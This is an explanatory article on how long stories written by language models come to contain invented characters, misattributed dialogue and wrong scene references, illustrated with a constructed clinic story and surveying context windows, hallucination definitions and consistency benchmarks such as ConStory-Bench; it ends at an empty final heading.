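# Invented characters, misattributed dialogue and wrong locations in long stories written by language models

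## How a language model writes a long story

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large amount of existing writing. Language models are best known as chatbots and programming assistants, but they also write fiction, and researchers now test them on stories as long as novels. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had two current models write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words.

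Long stories are hard to keep consistent because each new chapter has to agree with everything established in earlier chapters, and the number of established details keeps growing. Three of the resulting mistakes concern people and places. An invented character is someone who appears as if the reader already knew them but was never introduced. A misattributed line is dialogue given to a different character than the one the story requires. A wrong scene reference is a mention of a place that contradicts where the story has put a character, an object or an event.

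### A constructed example

The story below is constructed for illustration; no model produced it. It has four named characters and two locations.

Anna is the only surgeon at a small harbour clinic, and Idris is the only nurse. In chapter one, at the clinic, Anna stitches a cut in Josefa's hand while Idris assists, and the narrator mentions that the two of them run the place alone. Josefa talks about sailing her father's boat in the summer. Chapter two moves to the boatyard on the far side of the harbour, where Anna finds the father, Bram. He admits that he sold the boat in March and has told nobody. He locks the sale papers in the desk in the boatyard office, and then he and Anna walk round to the clinic so that he can break the news to his daughter himself. Chapter three opens there:

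> Idris was still sitting by Josefa's bed when Anna and Bram came in. Marta had finished the evening round, as she always did, and gone home. "I sold the boat in March," Idris said. "I ought to have told you, Josefa." Anna went to the desk at the end of the ward, where Bram had locked the sale papers that afternoon, and waited for him to find the key.

Marta is an invented character. Nobody has mentioned her before and chapter one leaves no room for another member of staff, yet "as she always did" treats her as already established. The confession is a misattributed line, because the boat was Bram's and he came to the clinic to say this. The desk is a wrong scene reference, because the desk with the papers is in the boatyard office. The prose itself is fine, and a reader who started at chapter three would notice none of these errors. One sentence in chapter one about an evening helper would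 have made Marta legitimate, so the test for an error has to cover more than the passage itself.

### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. To extend a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then selects one token, often by sampling (a random draw weighted by those probabilities), and adds it to the end of the text. The model then repeats the process on the longer text.

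*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidates, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Those candidates are actions of a customer-support program, but the same calculation works for names. Suppose the clinic story has reached the words "The evening round fell to", and the candidates are, in order, Idris, Anna, Josefa and Marta, each a single token. The probability of a name is exp(score/T) divided by the sum of exp(score/T) over all the candidates, where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, Idris gets 64%, Anna 20%, Josefa 14% and Marta 2%. Marta's share rises to 8% at T = 2, where the distribution is flatter, and falls to 0.1% at T = 0.5. A decoder can also discard the least likely names before it picks one. If it keeps only as many of the most likely names as it needs to reach 90% at T = 1, it keeps the first three and discards Marta.

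Random sampling can put an unlikely name into a story. A low temperature reduces that risk only when the right name has the highest score. If the model scores Marta above Idris, the right name, a low temperature makes the mistake nearly certain. Once "Marta" is on the page, the model computes every later token from a text that includes her, and the basic generation loop has no step that checks her against chapter one.

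### The context window

A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it writes the next word. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The window holds the user's instructions, any earlier text the system supplies, and the answer written so far.

OpenAI's specification page for GPT-6 Astra lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, and most of Anthropic's current models have a window of one million. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a 100,000-word novel takes about 133,000 tokens, so a window of either size could hold it seven times over. However, both companies limit a single output to 128,000 tokens, slightly less than the novel needs, and any reasoning the model writes before its answer counts toward that limit.

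A model computes everything about Anna or the desk from the ordered words in the window and keeps no separate cast list. Software stores intermediate results to save time, but these derive from the same text. A model may well list the characters in its reasoning before it writes, but whether that list is still in the window at the next request depends on the product. Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for its newer models and removes it for older ones. The window can also lose parts of the story itself, because some chat services drop the oldest text first when a conversation outgrows the window, and developers can turn on a feature that replaces the early part of a conversation with a summary.

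Researchers have tried building a cast list into the model. In *Towards Coherent and Consistent Use of Entities in Narrative Generation*, Papalampidi, Cao and Kočiský (2022) added a memory with one slot for each character or other participant. The program filled the slots from a list at the start and updated them as the story went on. The researchers had noticed that in stories written by the models of the time, the protagonists tended to disappear after a while and new, irrelevant characters took their place. One of their generated examples begins with Daffy Duck at a football game and turns several sentences later to a Mayor Bill Breen and his plans for a vacant house. Those models were far weaker than today's. More recent systems mostly leave the model unchanged and put notes about the cast into the context window as ordinary text.

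### One continuous output, or chapter by chapter

The simplest way to get a long story is to ask the model for all of it at once. The exact text of everything it has written so far then stays in its context window. However, the model may miss the requested length or run into an output limit. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in a single output, only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash were within a fifth of that length, compared with 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They chose to cap each output at 32,768 tokens, including reasoning, which left little or no room for a 20,000-word story. The current commercial limit is about four times as high, but a full-length novel would still come close to it.

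The alternative is to write the story chapter by chapter. In Wan and Chen's set-up, a planning stage produces a premise and then an outline that gives each chapter a title, a description and a target length. A 10,000-word story has ten chapters and a 100,000-word story has forty. The system then requests the chapters one at a time, without changing the outline. Nothing carries over automatically from one request, or call, to the next. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the input to a call contains only what the system puts there, which may be all or part of the earlier material. Even a model with a million-token context window can therefore write chapter three without any of the text of chapter two in its input.

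The most faithful input is the full text of the earlier chapters, but this means sending the same pages again with every call. For forty chapters of 2,500 words, the last call would include 97,500 words of earlier story, and all forty calls together nearly two million words, or about 2.6 million tokens. That is hardly prohibitive, since Wan and Chen's method, which sends much shorter summaries, used 2.3 million input tokens for a novel of that length, including retries. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the context window fills, so the model may not use a fact even when it is in the window.

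A rolling summary is a short account of the earlier chapters, which the system rewrites after each new chapter and gives the model in place of the full text. In one of Wan and Chen's 100,000-word stories, the summary had reached 4,278 words near the end and replaced roughly 90,000 words of prose. They instruct the summarising model to preserve the characters' situations, the main events, the chronology and unresolved plot points, and to compress settled matters instead of retelling scenes or dialogue. A summary of the clinic story made this way would almost certainly include Bram's sale of the boat but might omit the desk. *StoryBox* (2025) describes a variant that keeps a separate summary of every finished chapter and adds information retrieved for the current chapter.

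Retrieval means searching the earlier material for whatever seems relevant to the next chapter. It can recover exact wording that a summary has lost, but it can also return outdated information. In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) give the example of an object that changes place, where the search may return a passage from before the move. They store structured notes instead. A character's entry has fields for location, goals and knowledge, and an object's entry has fields for owner, location and condition. They update the entries after each finished chapter and keep the older states as history. The entry for the sale papers would list their location as the boatyard desk.

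Many systems combine several of these. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) builds the prompt for each writing call from the outline, a rolling summary, the preceding passage or chapter, the current request and a selection of stored records. In two of its writing tests, that selection included up to 12,000 tokens of records. The records separate what is true in the story from what each character believes. If Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it to a hollow book while he is out, Leo should look in the drawer when he returns. A single entry with the key's latest location could lead the model to write that he looks in the book.

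Structured notes can grow into something like the missing cast list. Wan and Chen's own system keeps an entry for each character, which the model rewrites as the story changes, along with lists of past events and unfulfilled plot promises. By the end of one 110,700-word story, the notes covered 17 characters and ran to about 18,500 words. But the model that writes the prose also writes the notes, and nothing checks a new entry against the earlier chapters. In one of their stories, a Bishop Armitage gives an order in the opening chapter, but four chapters later he is called Bishop Haldane. The model recorded the new name in the notes and used it in the later chapters.

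### Entities, mentions and coreference

An entity is a person, place or object that a story refers to, and each expression that refers to it is a mention. Two mentions corefer when they refer to the same entity. The clinic story contains this sentence: "Anna signed the chart, and when the surgeon looked up she saw that Josefa was awake." "Anna", "the surgeon" and "she" are three mentions of one entity. Readers know this from chapter one, which establishes that Anna is the clinic's only surgeon. Without that chapter, they could reasonably think the surgeon was another woman in the room.

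A novel contains thousands of these links. Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, marked every mention of a character in three full-length French novels and found about 13,000 per book. Three-quarters were pronouns, 13% were names, and 12% were descriptions such as "her husband". They also measured the distance from each mention to the previous mention of the same character, counted in mentions of any character. For 95% of pronouns, the distance was seven mentions or fewer. For names and descriptions it could be 270, and in the most distant 1% of cases it exceeded 1,700.

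These figures come from human novels, and a model's stories may have different proportions. Still, they suggest why a chapter can read smoothly and be wrong. A pronoun usually depends on text a few lines away, which is in the context window under every method of writing. A returning character's name may depend on a chapter that the system has since reduced to a one-sentence summary. In the faulty passage, the "she" in "as she always did" clearly refers to Marta, who is named half a sentence earlier, but the story never mentions Marta before that.

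## When an invented detail is an error in fiction

Every character in the clinic story is invented, so Marta is not an error merely because she is invented. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean fluent text that a language model produces without proper support. They developed the idea for tasks that start from a source text, such as translation and summarisation. A story usually has no source text, and most of its content is supposed to be new.

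### Contradicting a source and adding to it

The usual distinction between types of hallucination comes from work on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted any part of a summary as hallucinated if the input document did not support it, and divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, such as a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. It may be true, and even useful, but most researchers treat it with caution because the source cannot confirm it.

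The intrinsic category works for fiction if the earlier chapters serve as the source. If chapter two puts the desk in the boatyard office, chapter three contradicts the source by putting it in the ward. The extrinsic category does not work, because nearly every sentence of a new chapter adds something that the earlier chapters neither support nor contradict. *HalluLens* (Bang et al., 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, but that does not help, because the training data contains nothing about this story's Anna or her clinic.

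A check against a source can also miss real errors. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, had GPT-4o-mini summarise a fairy tale about a plot to poison an earl. The summary names only Countess Fraukirk as a plotter until the end, when "Fraukirk and Helga" escape to Scotland. Helga is in the original tale, so a check against the source would not flag her, but someone who reads only the summary has no idea who she is.

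In *Hallucination or Creativity*, Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026) turned scientific papers into stories for general readers. One detector flagged a harmless comparison between a system called HERMES and the Greek messenger god, but missed a real error in the same story, which expanded "FM" as "flash memory" when the paper meant "foundation models". They settled on a simpler check that flags any person or organisation absent from the paper, but this check would flag every invented character in a novel.

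Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that "hallucination" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as true. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, answers that he is fictional and has none. The answer contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world, so whether it is an error depends on which of the two is the standard. They therefore ask for a reference world, a statement of which parts of it the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. A model hallucinates when it makes a claim that is false in the reference world. A claim whose truth is unknown does not automatically count as a hallucination.

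For a story, the reference world is the story so far and the user's instructions. A new detail that contradicts neither counts as unknown, which is allowed. The reference world can include text the model never received, so if chapter three contradicts chapter one, it is wrong even when the system left chapter one out of the input.

### A definition based on established facts

A definition for fiction can rest on three premises:

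1. The story so far and the user's instructions establish facts.
2. A later passage can contradict an established fact, or rely on a fact that nothing has established.
3. A detail that does neither is ordinary invention.

A story hallucination is therefore a passage that contradicts an established fact or relies on one that was never established. The misplaced desk and Idris's confession are errors of the first kind, and Marta is an error of both kinds.

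Some things are true in a story even though the text never states them. Ahuja and colleagues draw on the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in *Truth in Fiction* (1978) that readers carry their beliefs about the real world into a story unless something in it gives them reason not to. Readers can therefore infer that Sherlock Holmes lives closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, although the text never states this. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone and reporters then investigate his last word. These events contradict each other only if the viewer applies the common-sense belief that nobody hears a man who dies alone.

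Ahuja and colleagues also give a formal definition of a continuity error. Let F be the set of all statements that are true in the story. A statement φ is a continuity error if the other statements together imply that it is false:

F \ {φ} ⇒ ¬φ

An extended version of the formula also includes the beliefs that readers carry over into the story. In the clinic example, one sentence puts the desk in the ward and another puts it at the boatyard. The formula counts both as errors, because removing either one leaves a story that implies the other location. The word "established" resolves this by order, so the earlier sentence stands and the later one is wrong.

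A second difficulty is that, in classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. If a novel contains two unrelated contradictions, removing any one statement still leaves a contradiction, so the formula counts every sentence in the book as an error. Lewis warned in a postscript to *Truth in Fiction* that everything comes out true in an inconsistent story if it is treated directly. In practice, a checker has to compare particular facts with one another.

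The user's instructions can also conflict with the story. If Bram sells the boat in March in the outline but in April in chapter two, chapter three can't mention the date of the sale without contradicting one of them, so somebody has to decide which takes priority.

People constantly rely on things that nothing has established, without causing any trouble. Someone who says "All Fred's children are asleep" assumes that Fred has children, and listeners who didn't know that will usually accept it. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) calls this accommodation. When a remark requires a missing assumption, that assumption comes into being, other things being equal and within limits. Stories that open in mid-action depend on accommodation. For example, "Marta had finished the evening round, as she always did, and gone home" would be a good first sentence for a novel.

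If readers can accommodate an invented fact, the passage has established it and there is no error. They cannot accommodate Marta's routine in chapter three, because Anna and Idris run the clinic alone. Readers can also accept a new event in a character's past, but not if the passage depends on a scene that should have appeared in earlier pages and didn't.

Another of GPT-4o-mini's summaries is a borderline case. In it, a girl named Karen loses her red shoes when her guardian has them burned, and later receives "the very red shoes she had admired". The summary mentions no other red shoes. In the original story, Karen had admired a pair on a princess. A generous reader could imagine that she had seen a pair in a shop window, but the phrase refers to an earlier event that the summary should have mentioned. The definition sets no exact limit on how much readers can be left to fill in for themselves.

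Helga also shows why checking for contradictions is not enough to find every error. The formula does not cover her, because nothing in the summary implies that she was not part of the plot. The model that Ahuja and colleagues used as a detector flagged her anyway, and they judged the flag correct.

The definition leaves out some faults. A story can be dull or abandon a plot line without any passage conflicting with another. Factual mistakes about the real world are harder to classify. In *Titanic*, Jack mentions fishing in a lake that did not exist until five years after the ship sank. This is a contradiction only if the film's world shares real history. Some lines of dialogue are too neutral to be wrong. If Idris says "Good evening" where Anna might have said it, the line contradicts nothing in the story.

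### Hard cases

A new character is legitimate if the story introduces them properly. Suppose chapter one says the clinic has two members of staff, and in chapter three a woman walks in and explains that Idris hired her that morning. She is now the third member of staff, which doesn't contradict chapter one because it describes an earlier day.

It is also usually fine for Anna to greet a man as an old friend even if the reader has not met him. One line about their schooldays is enough to explain who he is. The greeting is an error if the two first met in chapter two, or if the narrator refers to scenes with him that never took place.

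A character's change of name can be hard to classify. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane without explanation. The new name contradicts the old one if they are the same man, and Haldane is an invented character if they are not. The passage is wrong either way, but a count of errors by type would depend on which reading the checker chose.

Two characters may share a name. If a story has a surgeon named Anna, and an Anna who runs a bakery appears in chapter four, readers may not know whether she is a second woman or the surgeon with a contradictory job. Until the text makes this clear, readers can't use the definition to decide whether the bakery job is an error.

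An alias can turn an apparent mistake into part of the plot. For example, chapter nine might reveal that Marta is Bram's sister, who has been secretly helping at the clinic under a false name. Chapter three is then correct when judged against the whole book. If the book is unfinished, any judgment is provisional unless the outline already contains the secret. A model might also make a mistake and explain it away six chapters later. The finished text could be identical to one the model had planned, and the definition treats the two alike.

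Lies and unreliable narrators can also look like errors. In one folk tale that Ahuja and colleagues used, a traveller's white bear drives a pack of trolls out of Halvor's house. A year later a troll asks whether Halvor still has his big cat, meaning the bear, and he answers that she is under the stove with seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction because the bear belonged to the traveller, but Halvor was bluffing. A character's statement may be false within the story, and so may a narrator's if the story gives reason to doubt the narrator. Without any such reason, it may be impossible to tell a deliberately unreliable narrator from an error.

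### Characters who know too much

Research on role-play, in which a chatbot speaks as a particular person, uses the similar term "character hallucination" for cases where the persona knows something it should not. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to earlier work and gives the example of Julius Caesar discussing his favourite movie. Its own test of 10,895 questions places each of 14 characters at a particular moment in a published series. Harry Potter in his fifth year at school should not mention his marriage to Ginny Weasley, and a character who missed an event should not claim to have seen it. GPT-4o, one of the leading models in 2024, had significant problems with the test.

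Harry's marriage is a fact in the books, so the mistake concerns who knows about it and when. A generated story can contain the same mistake. If Josefa thanks Bram for being honest about the boat before he has told her, the passage contradicts what the story has established that she knows. This is a story hallucination even though it involves no invented character.

### Does invention require hallucination?

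Some researchers argue that a model's ability to invent is linked to its tendency to hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a version of this claim for a simplified mathematical world. True statements there are a tiny share of all possible statements, and a model cannot distinguish unseen true statements from unseen false ones. A model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will therefore, with high probability, also produce false ones. But "true" in this framework means only that a statement belongs to the source of the training data, so the framework cannot describe a new statement as true in a new story.

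In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied two models that are small by current standards, with seven and eight billion parameters. They replaced the output of one internal component at a time with its average value to find the ten in each model whose loss most reduced the creativity of its stories. Switching off several of these also improved the model's accuracy on trivia questions more than switching off random components did. They then computed a "creativity direction" from the difference between the model's internal states when it wrote unconventional stories and when it wrote ordinary ones. Pushing the model along that direction made its stories more surprising and its trivia answers worse, and pushing it the other way had the opposite effects.

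This is good evidence of shared mechanisms in those two models. However, hallucination here meant a wrong trivia answer, and the stories in the steering test had at most five sentences, which leaves little room for contradictions.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, found a less consistent relationship. They applied methods for reducing hallucination to several models and measured how varied the wording of the models' stories was. Having the model draft a text, question its own claims and revise raised variety by about 2 to 8%. Adjusting the next-word scores by subtracting predictions from the model's earlier layers lowered it by about the same amount. Neither study counted contradictions within stories, so it remains open whether more inventive models contradict themselves more often.

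### Errors in summaries and retellings

Ahuja and colleagues built FlawedFictions to test whether models can detect continuity errors. They took a fact from the first act of a human-written story, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten remainder. Human readers confirmed that the combined story contained a real error. On 414 stories averaging 731 words, half of them with a planted error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76% of the time, the same as human readers. On 200 stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model was right only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

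They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for errors in texts that models had written, with a second pass to verify each finding. It flagged an error in 31% of a set of original fairy tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them, the lowest rate for any tested model's summaries. In a second set of stories, it flagged an error in 14% of the originals, 27% of the modern retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini.

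These figures are rough because, when tested on planted errors, the detector missed 37% of them and 19% of its alarms were false. The models date from 2024 and the generated texts were about a thousand words long, so the results are indirect evidence about long original stories from current models.

The individual cases show more about causes. Many of the errors came from omissions. One summary has a dragon fall asleep for a year and then chase a prince, but omits the scene in which his brothers wake him. In a retelling of a ghost story, three men sit waiting in a haunted house when one of them, Palmer, walks in from outside. The retelling omits the original's mention that he had left. Palmer's entrance is a wrong scene reference, and a rolling summary with the same omission could cause one in the next chapter.

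### Commitments in interactive stories

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested stories that develop in response to a player. In their benchmark, NCP-Bench, a model narrates and a second model plays one of the characters. Each of its 100 scenarios comes from a film synopsis and begins with a ledger of established facts. It also has a fixed set of commitments, which come in three types:

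- An invariant must stay true for part of the story, such as the player remaining undercover until someone exposes them.
- An ordering commitment requires one event to come before another, such as an alliance before a betrayal.
- An achievement must happen eventually, such as the player obtaining the evidence.

This is broader than the definition of story hallucination, because it includes things that the story still has to do.

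The player sees only what its character could know and tries to cause trouble, for example by rushing ahead in the plot or accusing someone without evidence. After each reply from the narrator, a separate model checks whether the reply conflicts with the ledger or the commitments, and whether it ignored the player's action. A second check must confirm any conflict. If no conflict is confirmed, the system adds the new facts to the ledger and marks outdated ones as no longer true. The run ends at the first confirmed conflict, after 100 turns, or when the story has met every achievement commitment.

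| Narrator | Average turns | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs with a commitment conflict | Runs with an ignored action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

A single run can fail in more than one way, so a row can add up to more than 100%. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's GPT-6 models have since overtaken, had no conflicts after 20 turns in 42% of its runs. Across all six models, only 3.5% of runs reached 100 turns without a conflict. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, lasted more turns without a conflict than four much newer models, so the number of conflict-free turns probably depends on how much happens in each reply as well as on consistency. DeepSeek-V3.2 got furthest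 through the plots despite its shorter runs.

One of the fact conflicts is a wrong scene reference. For example, the ledger may place a character on a bridge, and the narrator then describes them in a doorway without explaining how they got there. The benchmark does not count such cases separately, nor does it count invented characters or misattributed lines. Human experts reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed only four, all over whether something in the story had changed or a character had learned something new. The benchmark covers only stories told in chronological order along a single thread, so it excludes flashbacks and parallel perspectives.

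Difficult players explain part of the failure rate. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a cooperative player, its average run grew from 22 turns to 46. The share of runs with a fact conflict fell only from 60% to 56%, but because the runs were twice as long, the rate per turn fell by more than half.

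## How often long generated stories contradict themselves

The main direct evidence comes from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 33 language models and writing systems write thousands of long stories, then used another model to search them for contradictions. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, counts many kinds of contradiction, only some of which involve characters or places.

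### The stories and the checker

Li and colleagues took stories from seven public collections. They used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to turn each one into a request for a new story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The 2,000 requests cover four tasks:

- Generation (751 requests) gives a minimal plot idea and leaves the rest to the model.
- Continuation (432) asks the model to extend an opening.
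- Expansion (422) supplies a fairly complete outline to develop.
- Completion (395) fixes the beginning and the ending.

One generation prompt asks for a story about a dog with chronic pancreatitis that has to give up table scraps, with scenes at the vet's office, at mealtime and during an overnight crisis. The published example prompts for all four tasks are about this short, so the model itself writes nearly every fact that its story could contradict.

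The checker, which also runs on o4-mini, works in four stages. It first searches the story for suspicious passages, with a separate prompt for each of five categories of error. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records its reasoning, the two quotations with their positions, and the type of error. Finally, it compiles everything into a standard report. In one contradictory story, for example, a box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", but a character remembers her grandmother giving the books away in the late 1970s, when the character was in middle school.

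The five categories contain 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Absolute time, duration, simultaneity, causeless effects, causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, skill fluctuations, forgotten abilities |
| World-building and setting | Core rules, social norms, geography |
| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities |
| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, style shifts |

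### Where the three errors would appear

None of the 19 subtypes exactly matches an invented character, a misattributed line or a wrong scene reference. The nearest for characters is "nomenclature confusions", which covers names that change or refer to the wrong person. The checker's prompt gives the example of Captain Richardson, who becomes Captain Robinson a few paragraphs later. Bishop Armitage's change of name would also belong here.

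Invented characters have no subtype of their own. The prompt for memory errors mentions characters who recall people "never mentioned before in the narrative", but in the clinic story the narrator, not a character, refers to Marta. The checker might still flag her because chapter one says that two people run the clinic alone. Without that sentence, the checker would have no conflicting statement to pair with the mention of her.

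A misattributed line has no subtype either. The checker could catch Idris's confession because chapter two says that Bram sold the boat, but it would file the error under a different subtype. If a misattributed line contradicts no fact, the only relevant instruction is the one about tone, which is to look for characters whose manner of speaking suddenly changes.

Wrong scene references fall under two categories. "Geographical contradictions" are errors about the places themselves, such as a city that moves or a distance that changes. In a "simultaneity contradiction", which falls under timeline and plot, a character or object is in two places at once. The misplaced desk fits the second category better.

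Li and colleagues publish error rates for the five categories but not for the 19 subtypes. The factual detail category covers errors in eye colours, ages and sums of money as well as names, so its rate is only an upper limit on the rate of detected name errors.

### Consistency error density

A longer story has more room for mistakes, so the benchmark reports consistency error density (CED), the number of detected errors per 10,000 words:

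CED = errors / (words / 10,000)

A model's score is the average CED of its stories. Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation with five stories. Three have 8,000, 10,000 and 6,000 words and contain two, three and one errors. The other two have 8,000 and 800 words and contain no errors. The densities are 2.5, 3.0, 1.67, 0 and 0 errors per 10,000 words, which average 1.43. However, the published example divides the total of six errors by the total of 32,800 words and gets 1.83 per 10,000 words.

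The main results appear to use the first method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 errors and 8,929 words per story, which would give 0.41 by the second method, but its published score is 0.520. The category scores match the second method, which explains why they do not add up to the overall score. The choice matters because averaging gives short stories a lot of weight. One error in an 800-word story produces a density of 12.5, the same as ten errors in 8,000 words.

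| Model | Overall CED | CED for factual detail | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.061 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.184 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 0.120 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 0.201 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 0.097 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
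| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.711 | 0.163 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi-K2-2509 | 1.300 | 0.630 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1.079 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The checker found about one error for every eleven stories by GPT-5 and one for every three by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long as GPT-5's and far shorter than requested. Apart from GPT-4o, these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

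Factual detail and timeline errors were the most common categories for most models. Most models had their highest error density on the generation task, where the request supplies the least material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a density of 0.67 on that task and between 0.39 and 0.50 on the other three. GPT-5 was an exception, with its highest density (0.19) on the completion task.

CED gives a flawless novel and a flawless paragraph the same score. Li and colleagues therefore also rank the models on each request by the number of words divided by one plus the number of errors. This measure strongly favours length. A 13,000-word story with one error scores 6,500, while a 6,000-word story with no errors scores 6,000. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write very long texts, ranks above GLM-4.6 on this measure despite having a higher error density.

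### Longer stories and later models

The number of errors rose roughly linearly with the length of the story. The correlation was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a story twice as long has twice as many errors, the number of errors per word is unchanged, so this rise does not mean that the writing gets worse as a story goes on.

Another study used the same benchmark and checker on some later models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, required stories of at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words and tested each model on 20 requests per length. When the models wrote without any added consistency system, their overall CED was as follows:

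| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.253 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.166 | 0.411 | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.066 | 0.642 | 0.660 |

Error density does not rise steadily with length for any of the three models. The samples are also very small. At 12,000 words, one error adds about 0.04 to an average over 20 stories, so the last column represents two errors for GPT-5.4-nano, eight for Qwen3.5-Plus and sixteen for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At the same length, GPT-5 made five errors and the older DeepSeek-V3.2 made nine. These counts are too low to rank the models reliably, but they show that some models released in 2026 still contradict themselves in stories that fit easily into their context windows.

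A model checking much longer stories can miss contradictions. Wan and Chen had a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read complete stories by an early version of their system. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000 words, so the reported number per word fell by half. According to Wan and Chen, this happened because the model cannot list every contradiction in such a long text. They now have it report only errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, though it still reads everything before them.

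### How many errors the checker misses

To test their checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. The checker reported 622 errors, 550 of which were planted. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 0.884. Its recall, the share of planted errors it found, was 0.550. Its F1 score, the usual combination of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), was 0.678.

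Two professional web novelists read the same stories and did much worse. They found 171 errors, with an F1 of 0.281, according to the study's text, or an average of 138.5, with an F1 of 0.229, according to its results table. By either count, they missed more than four-fifths of the errors. But they earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful editor would find. On Ahuja and colleagues' shorter stories, human readers did as well as the best model.

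A simple correction would multiply the published densities by precision and divide them by recall, which raises them by about 60%. GPT-5's score would rise from 0.11 to 0.18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.52 to 0.84. This assumes that the checker performs the same way on ordinary stories as on the test stories, which it evidently does not. In the test, it made 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story, which is four times the total number of errors it reported per story for GPT-5. Some of the 72 may have been real mistakes by the writing model. Natural errors may also be subtler than planted ones, in which case the checker would miss more than 45% of them.

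The choice of judge makes an even bigger difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.66 with o4-mini as the judge, or roughly one error every 15,000 words. In Wan and Chen's test, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, it scored about 6.2, or roughly one error every 1,600 words. The two tests also used different samples and slightly different lengths, but these are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

The judge's instructions also affect how many errors it finds. Wan and Chen told the judge to report only errors that come after a marker in the story. They tested this prompt twice on 20 short stories, first with no marker, so the judge could not follow the instruction, and then with all the chapters after the marker. The second run produced nearly three times as many reports with about the same precision. Of the errors from either run that a manual review confirmed, the second run found 91% and the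 first found 38%.

CED may also undercount contradictions. According to Wan and Chen, the benchmark's released code counts each subtype of error at most once per story, so two separate name errors would count as one. For all these reasons, CED is a poor estimate of how many contradictions a reader would find in a novel, though it is useful for comparing models under the same judge and instructions. Even that comparison could be biased if a judge gives better scores to models related to it, and o4-mini and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI.

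### Does the model know when it is making a mistake?

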